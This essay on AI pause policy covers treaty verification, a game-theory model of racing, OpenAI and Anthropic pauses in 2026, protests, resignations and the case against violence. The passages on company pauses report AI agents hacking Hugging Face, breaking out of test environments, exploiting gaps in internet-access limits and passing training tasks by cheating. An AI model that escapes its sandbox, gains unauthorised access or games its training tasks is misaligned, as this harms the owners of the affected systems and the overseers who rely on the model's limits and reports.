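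Large training runs are hard to hide. Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, in a data centre larger than Central Park. One Dutch company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one German company makes their optics, so a handful of governments could control the supply. Fithian and Holliday's plan assumes that the United States and China both want to stop, provided each can check on the other. Engineers are still developing the tools for checking.

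Carlsmith points out that governments can monitor chips much more easily than ideas. As researchers find better algorithms, any chips that escape the ban become more useful. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a training run each year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 after ten years, few enough to fit in an ordinary building. Restricting research, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, would slow this progress, but inspectors would then have to find out what small groups of scientists were thinking about.

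Carlsmith also separates stopping AI development, which he calls "red-lighting", from approving further steps once they are safe, or "green-lighting". Red-lighting is simpler, because to approve new systems, an international body would have to test them, and member states might have to share algorithms that they regard as secrets. Green-lighting could also put AI development under the control of very few people. But if governments agree on a halt and leave the approval process for later, they may have no safe way to end the halt.

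Both supporters and critics of an AI treaty cite nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons now. Supporters take this as evidence that rivals can contain a dangerous technology through inspections and control of materials. Critics answer that India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and that North Korea announced its withdrawal and later tested a bomb. The treaty banning biological weapons has a worse record, because the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret programme to make them.

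Nine nuclear powers is a much better result than Kennedy feared, but if an uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, even one country cheating successfully might be too many. The nuclear treaty also let the five leading powers keep their weapons, whereas an AI ban would require the leading AI powers to stop too. On the other hand, a secret bomb makes a country safer from its enemies, so governments would have much less reason to cheat on an AI ban if they believed that losing control of a superintelligence would destroy their own country.

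### When rival states would both stop

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to work out how much governments would have to fear losing control. In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely in a winner-takes-all contest is worth 0, and a catastrophe is a loss of C for each state. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. Racing improves a state's chance of winning against a rival that pauses.

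A state will keep to a joint pause if

C ≥ W · (1 − e^(−B)) · L / k − 1

and will pause even while its rival races if

C ≥ (1 − k) · W · (e^B − 1) · L / k − 1

In these formulas, k is the 15% risk from racing, and L is the state's chance of losing if both states make the same choice. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. B is the boost from racing and equals k/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about whether and how superintelligence can be built. The table applies the formulas to two equally matched states.

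| Assumptions | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the benefit, σ = 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

In the first row, a joint pause is stable if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. Most governments would surely rate the death of their whole population as worse than that. But if the ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, a joint race is stable too. Each state then pauses if it expects the other to pause and races otherwise, so inspections and diplomacy could decide the outcome.

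A race between unequal states is harder to stop. If one state would win 73% of the time, it will keep to a joint pause if C is above 0.4, but its weaker rival will do so only if C is above 2.8, because it would probably lose if both paused. If the gap is much larger, the leader may pause while the other state races to catch up.

The figure of 1.6 also depends on the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of experts. But *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports that the median researcher in a large survey put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at only 5 to 10%. If a government thought the risk was 2% and that racing would still give it the same boost, the figure would rise to about 18.

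Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried, citing the AI safety summit in Britain and President Biden's executive order on AI, both in 2023. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. A more serious limitation is that the model assumes pausing works. In the model, a state that pauses can still win the contest, and its superintelligence is then perfectly safe. This gives governments a reason to agree to an effective pause, but no evidence that a pause would be effective.

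### A halt that never ends

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) fears that developers could not restart after a pause. Wolajacy attributes AI progress to only two forces, Moore's law (the long-run improvement in computer chips) and the enormous growth in investment. In wolajacy's view, investors are easily frightened, so a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a period when AI funding dries up. Wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk.

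The argument shows why a restart might be slow, but not why it would never happen. The AI winters of the 1970s and the late 1980s both ended. Chips would also keep improving during another winter. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $31 million after ten years, and developers could pay for it without an investment boom.

Politics might stop AI development for longer than markets would. Many countries have banned human cloning, and it is unclear whether they will ever allow it. American regulators approved no construction of new nuclear reactors between 1978 and 2012, although nuclear power remained legal. Cloning is the weaker precedent, because few people want to clone themselves, whereas companies, armies and patients would press for AI development to resume. Nuclear power is more worrying because it also had powerful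 supporters.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk of a halt lasting an extremely long time. She compares people who worry about it to someone on fire who refuses water in case he can never get warm again. She argues that if superintelligence is as valuable as they say, future people are unlikely to forget about it. She also calls the stakes of overregulating AI "minuscule" compared with those of underregulating it.

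Her argument is more reassuring about humanity's distant future than about people alive today. If a halt lasts 60 years, later generations can still have everything superintelligence offers, but most of today's adults will have died before it ends.

On Bostrom's figures for remaining life, the average person would lose 97% as many years by missing superintelligence as by dying now. If we accept those figures and take the person-affecting view, which counts only existing people, each percentage point of risk that these people die before a halt ends offsets the benefit of reducing extinction risk by nearly a point. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, each point offsets about a third of a point. Grace could therefore be right about how likely a permanent halt is but wrong, on the person-affecting view, to call the stakes minuscule.

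Governments could make a halt less likely to become permanent by setting an end date and requiring a new vote to renew it. The proposed ten-year halt on training chips is closer to this than the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which sets no end date. But if developers know when a halt will end and can still buy chips, they may spend the time preparing to train the largest model they can as soon as it ends.

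## Whether pauses and protests are consistent with concern for safety

A company that stops training for two weeks while its rivals continue reduces the risk from AI very little, and a person protesting outside its office reduces it even less. Both acts are largely symbolic, meant to express a conviction or influence others. Critics call them useless and hypocritical, but neither criticism implies the other.

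Suppose a man believes that the dam above his town has a one-in-ten chance of bursting this year, and he puts a poster about it in his window. We can ask whether the poster makes repairs more likely, whether it is consistent with his other actions, and whether it is proportionate to the danger he claims to see. If an engineer notices the poster and inspects the dam, the poster has worked, even if the man has acted inconsistently by buying a second house in the valley. If he has moved his children away, his actions are consistent, but the poster achieves nothing if nobody reads it. A poster is also a weak response to a danger that large, unless he can do nothing more.

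### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on research tasks that could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, and wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

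OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but held back some smaller experiments, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company also reported a test, based on the Hugging Face attack, in which a model could try to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol model tried this in 56% of runs, and the new Astra model never did. This is some evidence that OpenAI used the time well, but OpenAI designed the test itself, and the result does not show how much of the improvement came from the pause.

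In September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after further security breaches. In one, an agent found a gap in the limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. At the end of November it was still unclear whether the pause had ended, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*.

Anthropic announced its pauses later than OpenAI did. Days before OpenAI reported its two-week pause, Anthropic was insisting that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August it described several pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside tests, so it stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models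 and, briefly, its internal ones. It also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks. The evaluations and most of that training had resumed by the time of the announcement.

The same post described an earlier pause that had drawn little attention. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to the tasks it uses in reinforcement learning for about a month, because it was producing tasks faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks, including some that a model could pass by cheating. In a later experiment, the company trained a model on tasks like these. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems.

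Anthropic announced another delay in the autumn. It put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. The company used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, and it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

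### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to add safeguards while others pressed on. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

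Anthropic's commitment to pause was easy to make in 2023, when no model came close to triggering it, and the company dropped it as models became more dangerous. That makes its future promises harder to trust. But if pausing alone would make everyone less safe, keeping the commitment would have been a mistake, and breaking it does not prove that the company never cared about safety.

Seven months later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned swarm of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. Under his three-step plan, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards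 and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any real extent, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models about what can go wrong, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a fair point about alignment research, but it is less convincing when applied to laws and inspections, which take years to set up, or as a reply to Grace's argument that a first pause makes later ones easier.

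Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, so the essay did not commit Anthropic to a stop. The essay is consistent with the February policy, since both are based on the view that a company should not stop for long by itself. In November he called the six-week delay "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He seems to think his company can lose weeks but not years. This position is coherent, but it leaves Anthropic to decide how much time it can give up for safety.

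Critics suspect other motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. A columnist in The Irish Times lists other possible motives, such as saving money on a very expensive contest, forming a cartel or heading off outside regulation, but still supports a slowdown because the risks may be huge and hard to contain. A company can ask for a good policy for selfish reasons, but if slowing down would also make Anthropic richer, Amodei's request is weak evidence of how dangerous he thinks AI is.

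### When rivals carry on

The usual objection to pausing alone is that it only hands the lead to someone else. Financial Express gives the example of OpenAI, which could lose its lead if it spent six more months testing a model while Anthropic and Google continued at full speed. Every company may therefore want a slower race without wanting to be the only one to slow down. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* makes the same objection about countries and concludes that "unilateral disarmament does not work".

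Google's behaviour last autumn gives some support to the argument that one company's pause may not lead its rivals to pause. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), while Anthropic was putting off its next training run. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's delay persuaded Google to wait.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They had no power to enforce this, but researchers seem to have complied until the following February, when scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules under which most of the work could resume. The precedent shows that a few scientists who stop first can persuade their rivals to join them. But those biologists mostly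 worked in universities on public grants, and a seven-month delay did not threaten the business of a very large company, as a pause in frontier AI development could.

A voluntary step by one AI company can also spread to its main rival. When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This was a much smaller sacrifice than a pause, however, and Mowshowitz writes that neither company has given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

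Another reply is that companies can agree in advance to stop together. In *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work and tell the others, who would pause similar work until the danger was under control. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that AGI laboratories should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Such a scheme would remove most of the disadvantage of stopping first, although competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. OpenAI's November proposal is similar. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each new level of capability, but OpenAI did not say who would enforce this.

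Without an agreement, a company can promise to slow down if all its rivals do. Anthropic made such a promise in June, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes it as "a pledge that never has to be kept". This kind of promise is weak evidence of concern for safety, since the company may never have to act on it.

A lone pause is better evidence of concern because the developer gives something up. When OpenAI gives up weeks of training, governments and rivals have more reason to believe that its researchers found something worrying than they would if Altman gave a speech. But this works only if outsiders can check that the pause happened and that it set the developer back. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see when it starts. In its share prospectus, Anthropic had told investors about a delay of more than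 a month, and a false statement there would be a legal risk, so the delay was probably real. It is harder to say how much the delay hurt the company, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, and its share price rose on the morning that Amodei announced the delay. Embedded evaluators could settle some of these doubts by publishing the dates on which training stopped and restarted.

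### Two weeks in numbers

At 170,000 deaths a day, a two-week pause would lead to about 2.4 million deaths if it delayed every future cure by two weeks. A pause by one company would cause that full delay only if rivals made up none of the lost time. If they made up nine-tenths of it, cures would arrive 1.4 days later, leading to about 240,000 deaths.

A pause also improves safety less if rivals continue developing AI. Bostrom's examples include assumptions that the risk of extinction is 20% and that safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

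| | Every developer pauses | One pauses and a tenth of the delay passes through |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to cures | 14 days | 1.4 days |
| Lives lost | 2.4 million | 240,000 |
| Fall in extinction risk | 0.08 points | 0.008 points |
| Lives saved, on average | 6.6 million | 660,000 |

On these assumptions, both pauses prevent nearly three times as many deaths as they cause. If the starting risk were 5%, both would cause more deaths than they prevented. In either case, the lone pause has a tenth of the effect of the other. Critics who call a lone pause pointless because rivals will carry on cannot also say that it kills 2.4 million people, and the company that pauses would be overstating its effect if it claimed to have made the world 0.08 points safer.

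The fraction need not be the same for harms and benefits. If the company that pauses has the most dangerous system in the world, its safety work may be worth more than a tenth of what everyone's would be. But the pause can do harm if a less careful rival takes the lead. Suppose the pause makes that one percentage point more likely, and the rival's system would have a 25% chance of killing everyone instead of 20%. That adds 0.05 percentage points to the risk, or about 4 million deaths on average, far more than the pause prevents. The danger is small while a company is using up a lead it already has, as Bostrom suggests it should.

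Influence can matter more than any of these direct effects. The value of a symbolic act is roughly the value of the policy it promotes multiplied by how much the act raises that policy's probability. If the lone pause makes a year-long slowdown by every developer one percentage point more likely, and that slowdown would lower the risk by two points, the pause saves another 1.6 million lives on average and loses about 600,000. For those who think a year-long slowdown would do more harm than good, this influence counts against the pause.

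### Fourteen days against extinction

Even if a pause does some good, it may be absurdly small for the danger a company describes. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes this complaint about Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research on later ones. He imagines that six more generations of Claude would pass before Anthropic could no longer stop its AI from taking over, in which case the waits would give humanity 84 more days. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h who offers to slow down to 50. After the November essay, he thought slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison, and that the driver needs to stop.

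If every developer fully stopped for those 84 days, a 20% risk would fall by about 0.5 percentage points. The pause would be worthwhile, since the break-even reduction is about 0.17 points, but a risk of about 19.5% would remain. Anthropic's actual rule would achieve less, because it binds only one company and lets that company continue safety research, as well as capabilities research that uses its older models. This is a very small response for someone who thinks the risk is anywhere near 20%.

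Amodei agrees that 14 days is too short and calls the rule a first small step. He wants Congress to impose a longer wait on everyone, but will not adopt one alone. Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do. That principle is hard to reject if stopping would actually delay the disaster. If a rival would destroy the world on the same date anyway, the company might still be right to stop so that it takes no part, just as people refuse to join a firing squad, but stopping would not give anyone another three months of life.

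### The employees' letter

Signing the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* was a milder step than pausing. The employees who signed it wanted a way to slow AI down if the world ever needs one, and did not ask their employers to stop anything. On the first day, 28 July, it had 1,134 signatures (867 named and 267 anonymous), according to a saved copy of the list. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

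Signing carried little risk for most signatories. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and the company endorsed it. Employees seldom get in trouble for signing a petition that their company helped write. Still, nearly a quarter of the first signatories hid their names, so some must have thought signing was risky.

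The letter seems to have had some influence. Amodei took the title of his September essay from it and linked to its website. In a letter on 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories to work together (New York State Assembly, 2026). They wrote that coordinated efforts to pace the frontier are probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

The employees had addressed their request to the US government, which was less receptive. In September, President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

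Asking first for a way to slow AI down is a modest request, but it is sensible for someone who believes only that AI may soon become too fast to control and that nobody yet has a way to slow it. It is harder to understand why an employee who expects extinction within a few years would do nothing beyond signing the request.

### Hunger strikes, marches and resignations

In early September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. He called on the company to end its part in the AI race and wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him. Within days, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began hunger strikes outside Google DeepMind in London. They asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that his company would stop developing frontier models if the other major developers also agreed to stop.

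Trazzi ended his strike after about a week for medical reasons, Sheremet after just over two weeks and Reichstadter after about 30 days. None of them got what he asked for at the time. In January 2026 an interviewer in Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in, and he said he thought he would. This is close to what the London strikers had wanted him to say, though Hassabis may have already held that view before the strike.

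PauseAI organises lawful protests and lobbying. In June 2025 about 60 people gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office to complain that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing the results of its safety tests. Two months later, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by PauseAI that made the same complaint. Google denied that it had broken any commitment. The demand was far smaller than the group's aim of a worldwide pause, which is probably why so many politicians supported it.

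Stop AI wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and uses civil disobedience. Its members have repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's office, and police have arrested several of them, but OpenAI has kept working.

Resignations have had clearer effects. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he did not trust it to build AGI responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI stopped using them and let him keep his shares. Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 was widely shared, reportedly gave up unvested shares. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) lists employees' resignations and warnings from former researchers among the events that came before Altman's discussion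 of a voluntary pause with rivals. The Hugging Face attack also came before it, so it is unclear how much Coxon contributed.

People who go on hunger strike or give up a fortune for their beliefs about AI are hard to accuse of insincerity, but their sacrifice is not evidence that those beliefs are true.

### Whether protest helps a cause

There is hardly any research on AI protests, but there is plenty on other movements. In a 2013 study, Andreas Madestam and colleagues looked at the Tea Party rallies held across the United States on 15 April 2009. Fewer people turned out where it rained, and places with dry weather later had more Tea Party activity and more Republican votes in the 2010 elections. Since the rain fell more or less at random, the rallies probably caused some of the difference. This is good evidence that protests can change politics, at least when the movement already has many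 sympathisers and a party to vote for.

Disruptive protest can reduce support for the groups that use it while increasing support for more moderate groups in the same movement. Matthew Feinberg and colleagues found in 2020 that people supported a movement less after reading about extreme tactics such as blocking a motorway, mainly because they identified less with the protesters. In experiments on 2,772 people, published in 2022, Brent Simpson and colleagues found that one group's radical tactics increased support for a moderate group with the same cause. The moderates looked more reasonable in comparison. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

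The climate group Just Stop Oil blocked London's M25 motorway in November 2022. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same people before and after the protest. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

If AI protests work the same way, Stop AI's blockades could make PauseAI's demands seem moderate while making Stop AI unpopular. That depends on whether the public can tell the two groups apart, which is doubtful because both are small and have similar names.

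Violent protest has a much worse record than nonviolent protest. Omar Wasow studied the American civil rights protests of the 1960s and found that nonviolent ones raised the Democratic share of the vote in nearby counties by about 1.6 to 2.5%. Violent protests after the murder of Martin Luther King in 1968 moved white voters towards the Republicans, by his estimate enough to decide that year's presidential election. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Movements may turn to violence when their chances are already poor, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much violence hurts their chances, but it gives no reason to expect violence to work better.

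### Working at a laboratory one fears

Critics often ask how anyone can believe that AI might kill everyone and still work for a company that builds it. Amodei says he faced this question before he founded Anthropic. His answer is what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company shows that responsible practices are possible and its rivals copy them. When new recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice.

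He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Whether Anthropic reduces the danger depends on which effect is larger. Suppose its influence lowers a 20% risk by two points, but the extra competition brings superintelligence forward by a year. If a year of safety research would have removed a tenth of the risk, which is also two points, the effects cancel out and the company has made nobody safer. It would still have brought cures a year sooner, so someone who counts only existing people might be glad that it exists, but for medical reasons rather than for safety.

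Amodei writes that "we would stop" if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz doubts that the company would notice in time, and sees no explanation of how it would. The promise would be easier to believe if Anthropic published in advance which findings would make it stop, and let outsiders judge whether it had made those findings. Anthropic attempted this in an earlier pledge, which it later withdrew.

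How well an employee who worries about AI can defend working at a lab depends on the job. Hubinger, who publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger, leads alignment research at Anthropic. He can argue that if he left, somebody less worried or less skilled would do the work. Coxon had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and doing that job well makes models more capable. That work is much harder to defend for someone who thinks models are improving too fast, and Coxon seems to have reached the same conclusion.

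Nearly everyone can use the excuse that someone else would do the job anyway, and people paid in shares have a strong motive to believe it. Employees who fear AI could test themselves by writing down what evidence would make them leave, before their shares rise in value. If they cannot think of any, their reasons for staying probably have little to do with safety.

### Why belief in extinction does not license violence

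Conversely, critics say that people who only hold placards cannot really believe a company might kill their children, because if they did, they would do something more drastic.

Someone who fears extinction from AI can expect a protest to fail and still have a good reason to go. As an invented example, suppose that 200 people spend an afternoon at a protest that has a one-in-a-million chance of bringing about a treaty, and that the treaty would lower extinction risk by five percentage points. The protest would save about 410 lives on average, or about two per protester. People who fear nuclear war also vote, march and write to politicians, and hardly anyone concludes from this that they don't believe in the danger.

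The same arithmetic does not necessarily justify violence, because an attack on a laboratory that had a tiny chance of preventing extinction could also make extinction more likely. It could discredit everyone who warns about AI, push developers into greater secrecy and make governments treat safety campaigners as a security threat. If an attack had a one-in-a-million chance of bringing about the treaty and a two-in-a-million chance of preventing it, more people would die on average, even before counting the victims of the attack. The research on other movements suggests that an attack is more likely to do harm than good. Yudkowsky argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that killing researchers would not stop the work either, since others would soon make the same discoveries.

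Violence would also be wrong for reasons that do not depend on these odds. The law lets people use deadly force to defend others, but only against an imminent threat and when nothing less would do. An engineer on his way to work poses no imminent threat. Even on Hubinger's estimate, there is a good chance that his work will never kill anyone, and people who want to stop him can still go to courts, parliaments and newspapers. An attacker would also be deciding for himself a question on which experts disagree. Yudkowsky and Soares do accept military force as a last resort, but by governments enforcing a public rule that a developer could obey.

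PauseAI tells its protesters to remain peaceful and obey the law. Stop AI breaks the law by blocking doors but says it is committed to nonviolence. In November 2025 it expelled one of its co-founders. According to Stop AI, he had assaulted another member who would not give him access to the group's money, and had said things that made his colleagues fear he would get a weapon and use it against AI company employees. The group warned the police and the companies, and OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices.

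On 10 April 2026, according to the police, a 20-year-old man threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco and then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. The attack injured nobody, and the police arrested him the same morning. He had written about the danger of extinction from AI and had posted in PauseAI's online chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack.

These cases show that talk of extinction can contribute to violence by a few people. That is a reason for campaigners to choose their words carefully, but not to hide what they believe, just as doctors should not stop warning about a dangerous drug because someone might attack its maker.

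If sincere belief in mass death entitled people to use violence, it would entitle supporters of AI development as well as opponents. Andreessen has called slowing AI a form of murder, and someone who agreed with him could decide that campaigners for a pause were killing 170,000 people a day. By that reasoning, he would be as justified in attacking PauseAI's office as the man who attacked Altman's house. Andreessen himself writes manifestos and invests in AI companies, and nobody takes his nonviolence as proof that he doesn't care about the sick.
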